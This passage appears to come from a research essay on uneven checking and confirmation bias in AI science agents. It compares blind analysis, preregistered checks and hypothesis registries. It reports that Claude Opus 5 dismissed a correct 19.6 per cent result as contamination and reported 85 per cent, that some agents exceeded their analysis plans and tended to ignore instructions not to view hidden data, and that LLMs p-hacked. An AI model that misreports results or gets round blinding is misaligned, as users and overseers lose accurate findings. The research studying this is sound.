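Deleting the user's expectation from an agent's context could reduce uneven checking as well as test for it, because an agent can't favour a result without some idea of which one is welcome. Whether this would help depends on the fault, since an agent that neglects all evidence needs to check more. If the agent checks unwelcome results harder, it needs a rule that fixes its checks in advance or a way to work without seeing which result it has.

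| Remedy | Procedure | Fault it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More checking | Make the agent deliberate longer and audit its own work | General neglect | Time, money and correct answers that the agent abandons |
| Equal checking | Fix the checks before the result arrives and run them all, whatever it shows | Unequal checking from any cause | Checks spent on results that were probably right |
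| Blind checking | Hide the direction of the result until the agent has settled its analysis | Confirmation bias and sycophancy | Flaws that only the real result would expose |

The agent in the four-cell example checked 70 per cent of unwelcome results and 25 per cent of welcome ones, so it missed 30 of every 100 planted flaws in unwelcome results and 75 of every 100 in welcome ones. If it goes over everything a second time with the same habits, it checks 91 and 44 per cent at least once and misses only 9 and 56 flaws, but the scrutiny gap grows slightly, from 45 to 47 points. If the agent instead spreads its original number of checks evenly, it checks 47.5 per cent of each kind and misses 52.5 of every 100 flaws in each. It misses as many flaws in total as it did at the start, but they are no longer concentrated in results that support the hypothesis.

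### More checking

LatchBio's *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* compares Claude Opus 5 under two scaffolds, Claude Code and Pi, on 508 randomly chosen pairs of runs. The model wrote about 25,400 characters of reasoning per run under Claude Code and 8,800 under Pi. It also questioned the problem more under Claude Code, while under Pi it tended to state its next step and carry on.

The two scaffolds had the same outcome in 87 per cent of paired trials. In the other 66 or so pairs, each scaffold was right about half the time. The difference in accuracy was therefore close to zero, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This fits Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that the scaffold explained only 1.5 per cent of the variance in task success. Pi cost about a quarter as much as the other scaffold.

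Extra work can fail to raise accuracy even when it corrects many mistakes. If *q* is the share of answers that would otherwise be wrong, *f* the share of those that extra work corrects, and *g* the share of right answers that it spoils, then

gain in accuracy = *qf* − (1 − *q*)*g*

If an agent gets 40 per cent of its answers wrong, then corrects 15 per cent of those but also changes 10 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy stays the same.

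LatchBio gives an example of a spoiled answer from a task to calculate how specific a marker gene was to one cell type, based on the cells in which it was detected. Under Pi, the model correctly calculated and reported 19.6 per cent. Under Claude Code, it calculated about 19 per cent, attributed this to contamination, and reported 85 per cent. It included caveats and called 85 per cent "the band center", which suggests that it took the middle of an expected range. Biologists choose marker genes for being specific, so 19 per cent probably looked too low. LatchBio describes no test for contamination, so the model seems to have dismissed the result without testing its explanation, and the extra deliberation gave it more opportunity to do so.

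In another task, the extra work did check the result, and it improved the answer. The model had to count the subtypes of monocytes, a type of white blood cell. Under Pi, it grouped the cells once and reported four subtypes. Under Claude Code, it repeated the grouping at 13 levels of detail, with 25 random resamples at each. It found that one group consisted of monocytes stuck to other cells, and arrived at the right answer, two.

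LatchBio also ranked 574 runs on one benchmark by how much statistical work they contained. The pass rate was 44 per cent in the lowest third, 56 per cent in the middle third and 63 per cent in the highest, and the median times were 3.3, 10.2 and 12 minutes. But nobody set how much statistical work the model did in each run, and it may do more on problems it is better at solving.

The paired comparison has weaknesses. Deliberation may have changed fewer answers than the 13 per cent suggests, because two runs under the same scaffold will also sometimes disagree. LatchBio runs its own benchmarks and chose which examples to describe. It also didn't record which results the model expected, so the comparison can't show whether deliberation made the checking more even.

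### Equal checking

To check welcome and unwelcome results equally, the hospital's agent would write down its checks before calculating any difference in missed appointments. It might plan to count the patients before and after each join, repeat the comparison by a second method, and run the analysis on a month before the reminders began, when there should be no effect. It would then run all three checks whether missed appointments had fallen or risen. The patient count would reveal that patients with two phone numbers were missing, even if the result was a welcome fall of 12 per cent.

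A surprising result may still prompt a check that wasn't on the list. The agent should be free to run it, as long as it states in the report that the result prompted the check.

The scaffold would have to enforce the list, because agents don't reliably keep to their plans. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration study, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it produced 53 on average and exceeded its plan in every run. Extra models aren't necessarily a fault, but an agent that is free to add them can do so only after an unwelcome result.

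Checking every result equally gives up the benefit of a good prior. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.8, equal checking left 13 errors and unequal checking left 5. An agent with strong earlier evidence could keep most of that benefit by recording its prior and deciding in advance how many checks each possible result would get. The checking would still be unequal, but it would be open, and the agent couldn't adjust it after seeing the answer.

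### A registry of hypotheses and evidence

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which applies the same formal requirements to evidence for and against a hypothesis.

1. The agent enters a hypothesis in a registry, with an observation that it predicts and a probability that it is true.
2. After a test, the agent attaches the result as supporting, refuting or inconclusive evidence and states a new probability.
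3. For computations and analyses, the new probability counts only if the agent certifies that the set-up was adequate and the result valid.
4. The agent can declare the hypothesis supported only at a probability of at least 0.8, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can also shelve the hypothesis with a reason.

The registry keeps every entry, so a reader can see how the agent reached each verdict. In one run, the agent gave a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.35, lowered it to 0.16 after a test, and declared the hypothesis refuted.

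The researchers tried the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours, and why. An ordinary planning agent running GPT-5.5 spent 83 per cent of its classified steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, the same model regularly updated its beliefs after attaching evidence. Part of this difference arises because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The paper doesn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

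Weaker models made less use of the protocol. They proposed fewer hypotheses, with GPT-5.4-mini averaging 6.7 per run and GPT-4.1 averaging 4.0, compared with 14.7 for GPT-5.5. They also left some hypotheses unresolved and developed one hypothesis from another less often. The protocol may therefore be least helpful to the agents most likely to neglect evidence.

It also doesn't guarantee equal checking, because the agent certifies its own evidence. An agent could follow every rule and still accept a supporting result without much scrutiny while finding fault with a refuting one. In the main experiments, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended as supported. If the priors were accurate, about one in five hypotheses with a prior of 0.8 should have been false. The paper acknowledges that the agent may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough, and suggests automatic checks or an independent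 auditor. Since the registry labels evidence as supporting or refuting, researchers could also count how often the agent refuses to certify each kind.

### Trying to refute every claim

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to try to disprove claims instead of defending them. They argue that agents have made it possible to produce plausible analyses with almost no effort. Failing tests rule out bad programs when an agent writes software, but reanalysing a fixed dataset gives it no new information about the world, so each further analysis mostly adds another explanation that fits the data. Only new experiments can reliably rule out such explanations.

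Until agents can run those experiments, Fa and Culjak propose that every claim come with the best available attempt to refute it. The agent would list alternative explanations and run checks that the claim should fail if it resulted from, say, confounding or an arbitrary choice of method. Researchers have often skipped such work because it took too long, but an agent that can produce an analysis quickly can also test it quickly. Even a claim that survives would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

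To illustrate the problem, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. The first agent found that scores on a 27-point scale of symptoms fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles per litre of vitamin D (*p* = 0.0006). The second found essentially no change (*p* = 0.855).

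The two estimates are compatible, although Fa and Culjak describe these conclusions as conflicting. In the same units, the second agent's 95 per cent interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the association. The prompts also steered the agents towards different methods, so the demonstration doesn't show what agents would do without that steering.

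The prompts made checking unequal. The first agent had to try one more specification if the association was "not negative", and the second had to do so if there was a correlation. In both cases, only an unwelcome result triggered the extra analysis. This analysis counts as a check under the coding rules set out earlier because the agents had to report both specifications. An agent that followed its prompt exactly would therefore have a scrutiny gap of 100 percentage points. Requiring the extra specification whatever the result would make the checking equal.

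Fa and Culjak worry mainly about a flood of publishable positive findings, but agents also need to try to refute null results, or they will miss flawed ones. These attempts also need to be sound. Opus 5's contamination story was in effect an attempt to refute a correct figure, and it succeeded. Fa and Culjak don't test whether their standard improves answers, but they cite POPPER, a system by Huang and colleagues (2025) that repeatedly tries to falsify a hypothesis while limiting false positives. They say it performed comparably to biologists with PhD-level training in much less time. However, POPPER works only on existing databases, and in one case it mistook an association in one kind of blood cell for evidence that a gene was involved.

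### Blind analysis in physics

Blind analysis removes the opportunity to treat welcome and unwelcome results differently. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 review by Klein and Roodman for the principle that physicists should settle on their method before applying it to the real data.

1. The physicists choose what to hide. They may set aside the part of the data where a signal would appear, or have a program add a secret number to the answer.
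2. They develop the analysis on simulated data, inject artificial signals of known size, and see whether the analysis recovers them.
3. They fix which data to include, how to calculate the uncertainty and what would count as a discovery.
4. Colleagues review the method and approve it.
5. The physicists reveal the answer and report it, together with any changes they make afterwards.

Physicists who can't see how close their number is to Millikan's can't look harder for mistakes when it's far from his. They may still make mistakes, but the answer doesn't affect when they stop looking. MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter argued in 2015 that other sciences should also hide results during analysis.

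The hospital could blind its agent by having a separate program shuffle the attendance records, so that each patient has someone else's. Any real effect of the reminders would disappear, but the tables would otherwise look normal. The agent would write its joins, exclusions, comparison and checks using the shuffled data, and a count of patients would still expose the faulty join. The program could also add a known rise or fall in missed appointments to some copies of the data and test whether the agent's code recovered it. After the agent submitted its final code, the program would run it on the real records.

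But shuffling would hide some flaws. If the hospital's code recorded missing data as days with no missed appointments, as in the earlier example, shuffling would scatter those false zeros among all the patients, and the agent could no longer see that they fell mostly on one side of the comparison. The agent could still catch some of these flaws by planning a few checks to run on the real data whatever the result.

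### Blinding agents in practice

No study appears to have compared the checks of agents that can see a result's direction with those of agents that can't. The closest example is the system that Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*. The system, which runs Claude Opus 4.8, starts with simulated data in place of the real data that would show the signal. It then analyses a random 10 per cent of that real data and waits for a person to approve the full analysis. Moreno and colleagues did not compare it with a system that could see all the real data from the start.

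One of their cases shows how unequal checking can return after the reveal. The agents were measuring how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, on a scale where 1 is the predicted rate. The first full result was 0.34, with an uncertainty of 1.20. The agents then found that the fit relied on an arbitrary assumption about background events. They replaced it with a direct measurement they had already made but hadn't used, and the result became 1.20, with an uncertainty of 1.13.

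The change was reasonable, and the agents documented it. But the first result was below the prediction by only about half its uncertainty, and that gap alone was little reason to suspect an error. We don't know whether the agents would have found the problem if the first result had been 1.20. They did also correct a mistake in their favor, a faulty test that made every fit look almost perfect.

A stricter system would report both results, or allow changes after the reveal only under a rule written beforehand. It would also prevent the agents from accessing the real data. Moreno and colleagues' agents had a standing instruction not to look at the hidden data, but the paper reports that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context.

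In a benchmark by Novák and colleagues, agents developed a particle-physics analysis on one simulated dataset. The evaluators then froze the code and ran it on 10 to 40 hidden datasets with different true values. An agent that simply remembered that the Higgs boson has a mass of 125 gigaelectronvolts would fail on a dataset where the mass was 115.

Freezing the code stopped agents from adjusting it to the hidden answers, but many analyses were still poor. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 60 per cent of the expert analyses' score, and agents often understated their uncertainty. We would expect this if blinding removes the influence of the result without making the agent more careful. When agents measured the Higgs mass, low-scoring analyses often failed a goodness-of-fit test. A blinded agent could run that test because it doesn't require the true answer.

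*Epistemic Blinding* (2026) tested a different kind of blinding, in which the model can't see the names of what it is analysing. Hiding names changed 16 per cent of a model's top 20 predicted drug targets in cancer research and 35 per cent of its top 20 choices in an analysis of company shares. With names visible, the model had favoured famous ones. Blinding didn't reduce the number of known drug targets the model recovered, but the paper doesn't claim that blinded answers are always better. The model could still see the direction of the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether hiding it would change how agents check.

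Researchers can also commit to an analysis before the model that will run it exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that they settle the procedure using current models, then run it with the first eligible model released afterwards. This reduced p-hacking in the paper's experiments, but four of the six later models still had at least one configuration that allowed it.

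If the agent has already seen the results, Gunsilius and colleagues' correction can adjust the *p*-value the agent reports. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to the intended 5 per cent. However, it requires many repeated runs and doesn't detect bugs in the code.

### Prompts and training that change the choice of tests

*Failing to Falsify* shows that prompts and training can reduce confirmation bias in how a model chooses tests. It doesn't cover how models check results, because the feedback in its version of Wason's task is always correct, so there are no false results to catch.

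The researchers adapted two methods psychologists had developed for people. Think-in-Opposites prompts the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property, such as a descending triple after an ascending one. Dual-Goal prompts the model to find two rules, DAX (the hidden rule) and MED, which covers every triple that breaks DAX. The feedback is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triple that breaks the hidden rule becomes an example of MED.

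The paper reports that these prompts raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent, but its detailed results show that this average covers only the six models that reasoned at length before answering. In the five tests without such reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from about 19 to 25 per cent, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13. Xiao and Yu's instruction to seek counter-evidence had similarly mixed effects on search agents.

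The researchers then tried to make the improvement last without the Think-in-Opposites prompt by using distillation, which trains a model on outputs from another model or from itself. They collected 72,000 turns in which a model following that prompt chose a triple, and trained models to make similar choices under the ordinary prompt. Models trained on their own outputs came close to the success rate they had reached with the Think-in-Opposites prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter version almost tripled its success rate.

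Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks. In the Blicket test, a model works out which objects switch on a machine by placing different combinations on it. Models trained on the number task did better than before, though not as well as models given a Think-in-Opposites prompt written for the Blicket test. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 60 per cent within six attempts, compared with 33 per cent for the untrained one. On a second set, it solved 40 per cent, compared with 30 per cent. The larger model's gains were small enough to be due to chance.

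The mathematics results are about correcting errors, which is closer to checking. But whenever the model answered wrongly, the researchers told it so and asked it to review its reasoning. An agent with a welcome but mistaken result gets no such warning. Researchers could test checking more directly by making a fifth of the feedback in the number task false, as Penner and Klahr did with students, and letting the model repeat any test. They could then see whether the training makes models recheck false feedback as often when it supports their guess as when it contradicts it.
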